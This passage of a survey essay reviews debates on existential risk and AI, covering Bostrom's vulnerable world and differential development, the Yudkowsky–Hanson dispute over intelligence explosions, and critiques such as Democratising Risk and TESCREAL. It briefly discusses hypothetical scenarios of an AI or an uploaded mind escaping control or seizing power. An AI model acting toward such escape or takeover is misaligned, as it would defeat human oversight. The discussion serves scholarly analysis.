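Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, objected from the transhumanist side. In an essay on IEET's website, he calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. In More's terms, Bostrom is precautionary when a transhumanist should be proactionary. Fuller prefers Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who planned for life after a nuclear war. He thinks such planning did good even though the war never came. He gives the internet as an example, since the American military wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack.

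The example is only partly right. An engineer at RAND did design a network that could survive an attack, but the people who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share scarce computers. A bigger problem is that Kahn's method only works if there are survivors, and extinction would leave none. Fuller replies that a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everybody. He may well be right, which is a good reason to prepare for partial disasters too, but total ones are no less serious for that.

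Fuller also asks where the cyborgs are, because he thinks Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and superintelligent machines and refuses to consider that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is unfair to Bostrom, who deliberately avoids tying humanity to a species in his definition. One of his 2002 scenarios concerns a human mind copied into a computer. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than everyone else, and then stops others from doing the same. Bostrom counted this as an existential disaster because one selfish person would rule the world according to their own preferences, even though that ruler would be human in origin.

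Fuller's best point is that people often come to want the kind of world they expect to get, so a generation that grows up after a great change may approve of it even if their grandparents would have been horrified. If so, the approval of future people doesn't show that things went well. Bostrom could agree, since he wants humanity to reach maturity without corrupting its values. But he then needs to say which changes in values are corruption and which are improvement, and the definition of existential risk doesn't help him do that.

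### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's account of what anyone can do about these risks starts from a view close to technological determinism. In a 2009 essay on the future of humanity, he proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He had made a narrower claim in 2002, that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

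He drew a policy from this that he calls differential technological development. He argues that governments, funders and researchers should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, they should delay biological weapons and bring forward vaccines and virus detectors.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that even if people will develop every technology they can, it still matters when they do so. This answers the objection that a government that cannot stop a technology presumably cannot control it either. A vaccine that arrives before the weapon it protects against may save millions of people. An invention's date also determines what sort of society receives it, so people who expect governments to become wiser have a reason to postpone the most dangerous inventions.

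If a ban on some technology has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a hundred. A government may therefore have real power to delay a technology even if it has almost no power to prevent it for ever. This is compatible with the conjecture, which rules out only permanent prevention.

Delay still requires some control. Somebody has to persuade or compel the laboratories to wait for those ten years, and a country can't do that if it can't get them to wait for even one. Bostrom hinted at the difficulty in 2002, when he wrote that what we can affect depends on how we define "we". One biologist can decline to publish a paper, and a treaty between all the major powers could do much more, but they won't necessarily sign one just because it would be useful.

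The policy also depends on knowing which technologies protect people, and AI shows how hard that is to judge. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that we will have to face its dangers eventually whatever we do, and that it could help us with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. For example, if AI and nanotechnology each had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, but a friendly superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%, then developing superintelligence first would lower the total risk.

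| What humanity develops | Chance of survival |
|---|---:|
| Nanotechnology first, then AI | 64% |
| AI first, then nanotechnology | 76% |
| Nanotechnology but never AI | 80% |

With these invented figures, AI should come before nanotechnology if both are bound to come, as Bostrom said, but avoiding AI altogether would be safer. Two of his assumptions exclude that option. Avoiding AI looks impossible under the completion conjecture, and it looks undesirable under his definition because a humanity that could never build a superintelligence would have stagnated. Someone who rejects both assumptions can accept all his estimates of risk and still reach the opposite conclusion about whether to hurry.

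In 2019 Bostrom accepted that advancing one technology may also advance others, and that discoveries give only partial clues to their dangers. He had worried in *Superintelligence* (2014) that engineers trying to copy human brains into computers might learn enough about brains to build a dangerous AI before they succeeded. Anyone who speeds up a protective technology therefore has to check what else the research makes easier.

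### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about what would happen after somebody built an AI that could do research. Hanson, who had also been an extropian, estimated that the world economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years since industrialisation. He thought machine minds might shorten the doubling time again, to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that growth would happen inside one project or across the economy.

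Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to happen inside a single project. He compared an AI that improves its own design to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement enables the AI to find, on average, 0.9 more, one initial discovery leads to ten improvements in all, and then progress stops. If each enables 1.1 more, progress continues until the AI reaches some physical limit. A small increase in ability could thus take a project from slow progress to an explosion, perhaps in weeks or hours, before anyone outside could copy its work. He also pointed out that human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans have been to the Moon.

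Hanson attributed that difference to culture. A human alone in a forest achieves very little, and people went to the Moon because they could copy and combine what millions of others had learned. He expected AI to develop similarly, with many projects trading parts and ideas and most progress coming from many small improvements. If a project invents a tenth of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from outside, doubling its own rate of invention speeds up its overall progress by only 10%, and its rivals can still buy everything its suppliers sell.

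Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagree largely about whether society would still constrain an AI. Yudkowsky thinks a forecast can leave out courts, competitors, customers and police, because the AI will outgrow them before they react. This is the assumption of separate effects, though Yudkowsky at least gives a reason for it. Hanson thinks all of them would continue to matter, and that an AI that broke its owner's rules would exist alongside many other AIs with an interest in stopping it.

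That would not necessarily make people safe. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a world of competing machine minds in which those that spend time on play, art or other unproductive activities lose ground to those that don't. Over time, the things people value might disappear even without an attack. Societies would have to coordinate to prevent this, since one that subsidised leisure on its own would also fall behind.

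Later developments have partly supported each side. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, and after three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a good design can matter more than accumulated human knowledge. But within about a year, Facebook and a group of volunteers had each built strong Go programs by similar methods. Language models have spread in the same way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reasons step by step, about four months after OpenAI first released one. Both companies depended on chips made by other firms.

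So far, advances in AI have spread from project to project, much as Hanson expected. This counts against forecasts that treat a single leading project as the normal case. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about a machine that can do nearly all of the research itself. Advances could spread steadily until such a machine exists, and an intelligence explosion could still follow.

### The vulnerable world

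By 2019, Bostrom gave institutions a much larger role in his account of danger. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, and he thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck.

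Bostrom illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, any of whom might destroy a city.

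The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

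- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many of them are largely selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. Some of the dangers he lists do not require a madman. If technology had made it easy to find and sink every nuclear submarine, each superpower might have concluded that it had to strike first. Ordinary selfishness would be enough if each person could save a little money by doing something that would ruin the world once half of humanity did it. He suspects that saving less than 1% of their income might tempt that many people.

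Competition can also lead careful people to take a risk that they would all rather avoid. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. If they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure, they would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. In a 2013 model, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to a race to build AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. They found that more teams, and better information about rivals' progress, could make a disaster more likely.

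In this account, the danger depends on both the technology and the society that has it. A cheap method of making bombs might ruin a world like ours but do little harm in one where every government could detect its use. Allenby and Sarewitz could accept that, and it partly answers the charge that writers on existential risk treat a technology's effects as separate from the society that uses it.

The same assumption reappears in Bostrom's remedy, however. He argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect the world against black balls in general. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

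If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 on a given day, officers would face 80,000 false alarms that day in a world of eight billion people. Their response would depend on their training, who appointed them, and what a government could do with recordings of its opponents. Bostrom includes safeguards in the scenario, but he says he will discuss hardly any of the downsides because people already know them well. Yet in 2002 he had listed a repressive world government among the existential risks. Without an estimate of that risk, readers can't tell whether the monitoring would be safer than the danger it is meant to prevent, and he accepts that a full evaluation would need such an estimate.

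### Dafoe on competition

The phrase "by default" does not explain why societies don't choose differently. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation that also defends a limited determinism. He argues that determinists and social constructivists can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis.

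He calls his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Groups choose their technologies and institutions for many reasons, but they also compete, and those that choose badly lose wars and markets or copy the winners before that happens. Landowners, engineers and politicians argued over the route of a single nineteenth-century railway, and someone studying it might fairly conclude that they could have built it elsewhere or not at all, but by 1914 all the great powers had built railways.

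Time matters for a similar reason. If a technology raises a country's annual growth from 1% to 3%, its economy will be about 10% larger after five years than it would have been otherwise, but about 2.7 times as large after fifty. A rival that refuses the technology may hardly notice the difference at first, but may later be unable to defend itself.

The argument is narrower than Vinge's claim that if a singularity can happen, it will. It applies only where competition is strong and the technology gives its users a large advantage, and both conditions vary. A power with no close rival can safely wait, and so can allies who trust one another. Adopting a harmful technology also puts a country at a competitive disadvantage. If an AI system were likely to escape its makers' control, the country that built it first would gain no advantage from it, though its leaders might not realise this in time.

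### Technologies that people refused or delayed

If Dafoe is right, countries should find it easiest to refuse technologies that would give their rivals little advantage. Human cloning is a good example, because it would offer little military or industrial advantage. Scottish scientists announced the birth of a cloned sheep in 1997, but since then nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person.

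In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, the researcher Katja Grace listed cases that are harder for determinists to explain, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops, large-scale climate interventions and the genetic modification of humans. She thought that genetically modifying humans would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country was pursuing it, even without an explicit agreement to refrain. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dafoe could answer that the advantage would take decades to appear, since the children would have to grow up first. Even so, the case shows that a country can pass up a long-term advantage for a considerable time.

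Her list also includes a deliberate pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The pause delayed the technology by less than a year, but the rules affected how laboratories handled it for much longer. This was a small example of what Bostrom recommends. In 2026 some AI laboratories paused parts of their work for safety reasons.

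Weapons are the hardest test of efforts to restrain technology, because rivals clearly want them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than half a century later, Bostrom counted nine, and partly credited treaties and other efforts against their spread. The scarcity of bomb-grade material also helped, as did American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own weapons. Controls on biological weapons worked less well. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspection system, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then secretly run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

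Grace's cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works. To estimate that, someone would also have to count the attempts that failed. Some of her examples may not involve much restraint. Nuclear power was held back by high costs as well as public fear, and she accepted that chemical weapons may not be very useful.

*No True Scotland*, an essay based on a collection of premodern cases in which technology took surprising turns, argues that these cases should make us think technology has more possible paths, and more varied ones, than people tend to assume. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico, for instance, put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have used carts. That may have been sensible, since they had no horses or oxen to pull them. The essay also raises the objection that such cases might reveal little about the modern world, where an idea can reach every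 country in a day. Dafoe's argument gives some support to that objection, since societies that don't compete with one another can stay different for much longer.

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that any ban could be completely effective, especially on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Training the most capable AI models has turned out to need huge data centres filled with chips that very few factories can make, so governments could find and regulate it more easily than he had reason to expect. But anyone who gets hold of a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost.

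## Critics of the existential-risk framing and their opponents, 2021–2025

By 2021 the study of existential risk had institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, several popular books and hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. That December, Carla Zoe Cremer of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in *Democratising Risk* that the field's methods were not yet good enough for so serious a subject. Cremer and Kemp (2021) agree that somebody should study human extinction, but object that the field's founders built their own idea of a good future into the definition of existential risk. They published a later version as a book chapter with the same title (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

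### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the founders' outlook the techno-utopian approach, and say that it rests mainly on three beliefs:

- Transhumanism, by which they mean the moral view that posthuman ways of living are worth exploring.
- Total utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better, whoever they are and whenever they live.
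- Strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future.

The beliefs reinforce one another. If posthuman lives could be extremely good, and every extra life adds to the total value, then a future with vast numbers of posthumans outweighs almost anything that happens this century. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, so a writer can fall under it without accepting every part, just as a capitalist country can have state railways.

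In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that few people combine transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes total utilitarianism among other theories. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which shows who transhumanists are but not how common their views are. They admit that nobody knows how many people outside the movement would accept its premises, so their claim is a plausible guess. They also accept that an unpopular theory may be true, and argue only that it is risky for a field concerned with everybody's survival to rely on one minority's values.

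The philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid this problem in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and leaves the question of what that potential is to a "Long Reflection" after humanity has made itself safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect something without knowing what it is. A permanent ban on genetic enhancement, for example, would destroy much of our potential if that includes becoming posthuman, but otherwise might do no harm. Ord can answer that we should keep as many options open as possible, and that almost everybody agrees about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept the point about extinction, which is why they want to study it separately.

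The wide definition also confuses the public. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance that humanity would die out. His figure also covers futures in which humanity survives but civilisation never recovers from a collapse or falls under a permanent tyranny.

### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field often seems to treat dangers as products of technological progress that nobody controls. They find three reasons for this. Some researchers accept Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, and some Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition. Others think stopping a technology may be possible, but that trying would be a poor use of limited money. Only Bostrom's conjecture is close to plain determinism, but all three views lead researchers to spend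 little time on bans.

Cremer and Kemp also can't tell whether the field believes that technology can't be stopped or that it shouldn't be. Someone who counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe has little reason to look hard for ways to stop technology.

The assumption that a dangerous technology is bound to arrive affects how researchers analyse risk. Disaster specialists divide a risk into the hazard, the number of people exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the harm that the response may do. An earthquake may kill hardly anyone in a city with strong buildings, while a weaker one can kill thousands where the buildings are poor. But if the technology is bound to arrive, reducing people's exposure to it seems pointless, and the main question left is which technology should arrive first. Bostrom's differential technological development is an answer to that question. Cremer and Kemp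 ask why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies across the world would be easier than banning one of them.

Critics of the existential-risk framing offer historical evidence that societies have more choice over which technologies they develop and use than determinism implies. The American military seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have declined. Early factory owners chose steam power over water mills, which were then more efficient and less likely to fail, because a steam engine could be placed in a town full of people desperate for work.

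Neither case weakens Dafoe's argument much. The military value of a longer rainy season was doubtful, so governments gave up little by signing the convention. The factory owners' rejection of the more efficient machine is evidence against the idea that the best engineering always wins. But cheap labour is an economic advantage, and Dafoe expects competitors to copy whatever gives them one. Cremer and Kemp make a stronger point when they say that the field ruled out bans without a convincing analysis of why bans would fail.

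### Dangerous precautions

The field's own estimates suggest that most of the danger comes from human activity. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for the chance that natural hazards will wipe out humanity. Ord's estimate of one in six is more than 300 times as large, though it covers more than extinction. Cremer and Kemp therefore find it strange that Ord considers AI the biggest risk but recommends research to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe instead of a delay or halt to its development. AGI would match or exceed humans across most intellectual tasks, and building it might cause the catastrophe.

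Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in the name of survival. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and much of the surveillance it allowed outlasted the emergency. Fear of a sudden nuclear war also led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the disaster's size and severity. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers didn't measure. The American examples are better evidence that emergency measures can be hard to reverse.

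The critics' main example from within the field is Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance. They argue that aspiring autocrats could easily borrow his reasoning, as Stalin borrowed from Marx, though they don't accuse him of wanting a dictatorship. They also think his assumptions leave humanity with only two options, either to develop dangerous technologies and watch everybody, or to stop and suffer the catastrophe of stagnation. They propose developing technologies selectively instead. A society could, for instance, improve its defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes but decline to build AGI.

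Someone would have to enforce that choice too. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan raises this objection to the philosopher Émile Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research. Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce one without some threat of military intervention. Inspectors could check large data centres without putting a camera on every citizen, but if anyone could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, a ban might need policing close to what Bostrom described.

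### Citizens' assemblies and absent voters

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of catastrophes from the ethics of what makes a future good, to state their assumptions, and to borrow better methods from climate and disaster research. Above all, they want ordinary citizens to judge policies, through surveys and assemblies whose members hear evidence and debate before deciding. They argue that this is fair, because everyone bears the risk, and safe, because voters are unlikely to approve a plan that might kill many of them. They add that diverse groups can solve problems better than less diverse groups of more capable people.

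That last argument depends on how good the citizens' judgement is. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a factual question. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Nobody knows whether citizens or experts would do better than chance on questions about a machine that doesn't yet exist. The argument from fairness doesn't depend on how accurate either group is.

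The first replies came on the internet forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and that includes many of the field's donors. Cremer (2021) wrote in a post there, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending donors. Several grantmakers answered that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the movement, offered to find money for more of it.

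A commenter called Rubi made the most substantial objections, complaining that the paper calls the case for differential technological development unclear without presenting it, and doesn't explain how future generations could take part in a democratic decision. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had only pointed out a lack of peer-reviewed evidence, and that a critique of a whole approach can't answer every counterargument. Rubi's first objection is fair, since the paper could have briefly stated the case, which is that a government may be able to delay a technology it can't prevent forever. The second applies to every way of making decisions, including expert committees, because people who aren't born yet can't take part in any of them. Cremer and Kemp also point to citizens' assemblies on climate change that recommended far-reaching measures, much of whose benefit would go to later generations.

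Another commenter attacked Cremer and Kemp's remark that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a long future without industry. The commenter noted that nearly half of all children died before industrialisation. Anyone who values equality or freedom has a reason to care about that, so this future would appeal to fewer people than Cremer and Kemp suggest.

### The TESCREAL thesis

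Torres and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, widened the charge from one research field to the whole race to build AGI. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined the acronym in 2023, and their full paper followed in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmists, like extropians, hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space. Rationalists belong to the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

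Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form a bundle that motivates much of the effort to build AGI. Their paper makes different kinds of claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of claim | What Gebru and Torres argue | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The ideals behind AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century | Who influenced whom |
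| Moral | Eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement, whose systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power while talk of "safety" helps it to evade accountability | Who suffers and who gains, and whether attitudes are the cause |
| About AI | Researchers can't make a system safe if it is meant to do everything, so they should build systems for defined tasks | Whether engineers can test general systems adequately |

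The historical claim is partly right. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. But the extropians took much of their politics from Hayek, who distrusted the sort of state planning that eugenic laws required. Bostrom rejects coercive eugenics, although he has written favourably about letting parents select embryos. Whether embryo selection should also be called eugenics depends on whether one thinks eugenics was wrong because it was coercive or because it ranked human lives.

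The moral claim conflates harms with their causes. AI systems have treated some groups worse than others, but a bank whose managers had never heard of transhumanism could train a lending program on biased records and get biased decisions. Showing that the ideology makes things worse would require comparing developers who hold it with developers who don't.

The claim about AI doesn't depend on the history. Engineers who build a program to read chest X-rays can list the kinds of picture it will receive and decide how many missed tumours are acceptable. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's objection as being to a system with "undefined" applications, for which nobody can write such a list. This is a good reason for caution, and Yudkowsky, whom Torres and Gebru place inside the bundle, also wants AGI research to stop. Developers can reply that they test general systems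 for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, but those tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

### Origins and truth

James Hughes, the democratic transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, answered these critics in a 2023 essay. They accuse the critics of conspiracy thinking for treating several philosophies, under the acronym TESCREAL, as one reactionary bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies and keeps the hope of liberation through technology. They were still arguing against the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

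Hughes is a good counterexample to the idea of a single ideology, since he has called for public provision of enhancement since the early 2000s. But the movements do overlap, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky would each fit most of the seven labels. People in these movements read the same mailing lists, which is enough to explain their shared ideas without a conspiracy.

Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but they agree that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds the rest. For example, an effective altruist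 may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Even an accurate account of an idea's origins wouldn't show that the idea is false. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. The forum essay *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If origins could prove an idea false, these would count against Gebru and Torres too.

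How people came to hold a belief still matters when outsiders can't check the belief directly. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone rests largely on personal judgement, so readers can't check it as they could a proof. If the people who give such estimates joined the field because they already feared AI, their average will be too high, and if those who build AI joined because they expected good results, their average will be too low.

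### Fear of extinction without longtermism

A person can take extinction seriously and reject all three pillars of the techno-utopian approach. A technology with a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive within thirty years would cause 80 million deaths on average. Malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, would kill 18 million over the same period if the rate stayed the same. Someone who counts only people now alive, and wants them to remain ordinary humans, would therefore have a strong reason to worry about the technology. Cremer and Kemp mention a related argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from existing.

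In this example, extinction and malaria are equally serious when the chance of extinction is about 0.2%. At 0.01%, the expected toll from extinction is 800,000 deaths, far fewer than from malaria. A strong longtermist might still put extinction first, because of all the people who would never be born. Longtermism therefore matters most when the risk is very small, and makes hardly any difference to someone who puts it at several per cent. Brennan therefore argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten everybody within thirty years will worry about it on almost any moral theory.

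The pillars do affect what people should do about the danger. Someone who cares only about people now alive needn't regard a world without AGI as a catastrophe, and can support a permanent ban on it. But, like the transhumanists who hope to escape ageing themselves, they may also be less patient than Bostrom.

### Sociologists on the movement

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety movement spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. For example, a newcomer might read a forecast on a forum, take career advice based on it, and later enter an essay competition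 about it.

Other young sciences also recruit through their own courses and prizes, so this pattern doesn't show that the community is wrong, but it does affect how much weight its members' agreement deserves. If ten forecasters put a risk at 10% after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Ahmed and colleagues describe practices, so their study can't show how many members hold a given belief or whether the forecasts are accurate.

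In *Effective Altruism*, a draft chapter, Gleiberman (2023) makes the stronger claim that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She draws on the writings of transhumanists and effective altruists and on grant records. In 2002 Hughes advised transhumanists to win support by promising safety and fair access. Gleiberman argues that they then presented their aims as humanitarian, first by promising to save lives and later by warning of extinction. She says effective altruism attracts people with malaria nets and then leads them to AI. She calls the warnings an inoculation, because someone who admits a technology's dangers is harder to accuse of blind enthusiasm.

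She also traces the movement's funding. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the name of safety, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $8 million for research on rejuvenation. The OpenAI grant equals about 15% of the $196 million that, by Cremer and Kemp's count, the funder had granted for work on AI risks by December 2021.

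These records are good evidence that people and projects moved from transhumanism into effective altruism, and that money for AI safety helped a company that sped up AI development. They are weak evidence of concealment, though, which a Trojan horse requires. Gleiberman herself quotes Bostrom telling a newspaper that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Her idea of inoculation is also hard to test, because if both praise and warnings promote a technology, nothing anyone says can count against the theory. Actions are a better test, and MIRI's campaign to halt advanced AI is hard to explain as a way of promoting it.

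### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Gleiberman adds that fear of imaginary machines diverts attention from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing ones cause. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, and then reported how much various risks worried them.

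Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. The study had so many participants that Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed if the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also didn't measure how politicians spend their time or donors their money. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing must choose between superintelligence and biased hiring software. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, but weak evidence about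 how budgets are allocated. Settling the budget question would require finding out whether money for work on extinction came from work on present harms or from donors who would otherwise have given nothing to either.

### Whether society will have time to intervene

Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument and two others that are common in newspapers but rare in academic journals. According to one of these, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument, we needn't fear extinction because an AI system won't go from harmless to lethal overnight, and people will have several opportunities to notice the danger and stop it.

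Suppose there are five such opportunities, and people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. But the failures may have a common cause. If there is a 10% chance that competition between firms or countries keeps anyone from stopping at any point, the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 10, and adding more opportunities hardly reduces it.

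The argument also depends on people acting on the dangers they notice. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. That was quick by diplomatic standards, partly because a few large companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes. Scientists had described global warming much earlier, but the world's emissions kept rising because so much of the economy ran on fossil fuels. Testing an AI system cannot show whether its developers could stop as cheaply as the makers of those gases, because that depends on their competitors, investors and customers.

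## Defences of techno-optimism, 2022–2024

Between 2022 and 2024, four writers defended techno-optimism at length: the philosopher John Danaher, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. All four think technology can make life much better. They disagree mainly about what else is needed, and whether markets will provide it or people must deliberately build other institutions.

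### Danaher's argument template

Danaher sets a higher standard for optimism than most people would. Many would call someone an optimist if they expect things to improve. He objects that if everyone in a wretched world received an extra ice cream every week, their lives would be slightly better but still wretched. An optimist has to believe that the good outweighs the bad, or that it will. An argument for techno-optimism then needs four premises:

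1. Facts: certain things are probably true of the world now, or will be.
2. Values: certain criteria are the right ones for judging whether the good prevails.
3. Evaluation: by those criteria, the facts probably show that the good prevails.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in making it prevail.

Danaher's main example is *Enlightenment Now*, a 2018 book by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker takes his facts from trends in life expectancy, child deaths, poverty and much else over the past 250 to 300 years, and he values the improvements they measure. He credits this progress to science, reason and humanism, and treats inventions as their means of achieving it. Transhumanists use the same form of argument, but their facts are predictions.

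The critics attack different parts of the template. Modis disputed Kurzweil's facts, and Kass would reject most transhumanists' values. Allenby and Sarewitz doubt the technology premise, because they think a device's effects on society depend on much more than the device.

### Five objections and a retreat

One of the five objections Danaher considers is that people disagree about what makes a life good, so a trend that pleases Pinker may not matter to others. Danaher suggests that optimists show progress on so many measures that a critic must either accept optimism or hold that nothing has value. But a critic may also care about something those measures leave out. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, many of them raised in factory farms. Someone who gives great weight to animals' suffering can accept all of Pinker's figures and still think that the bad outweighs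 the good.

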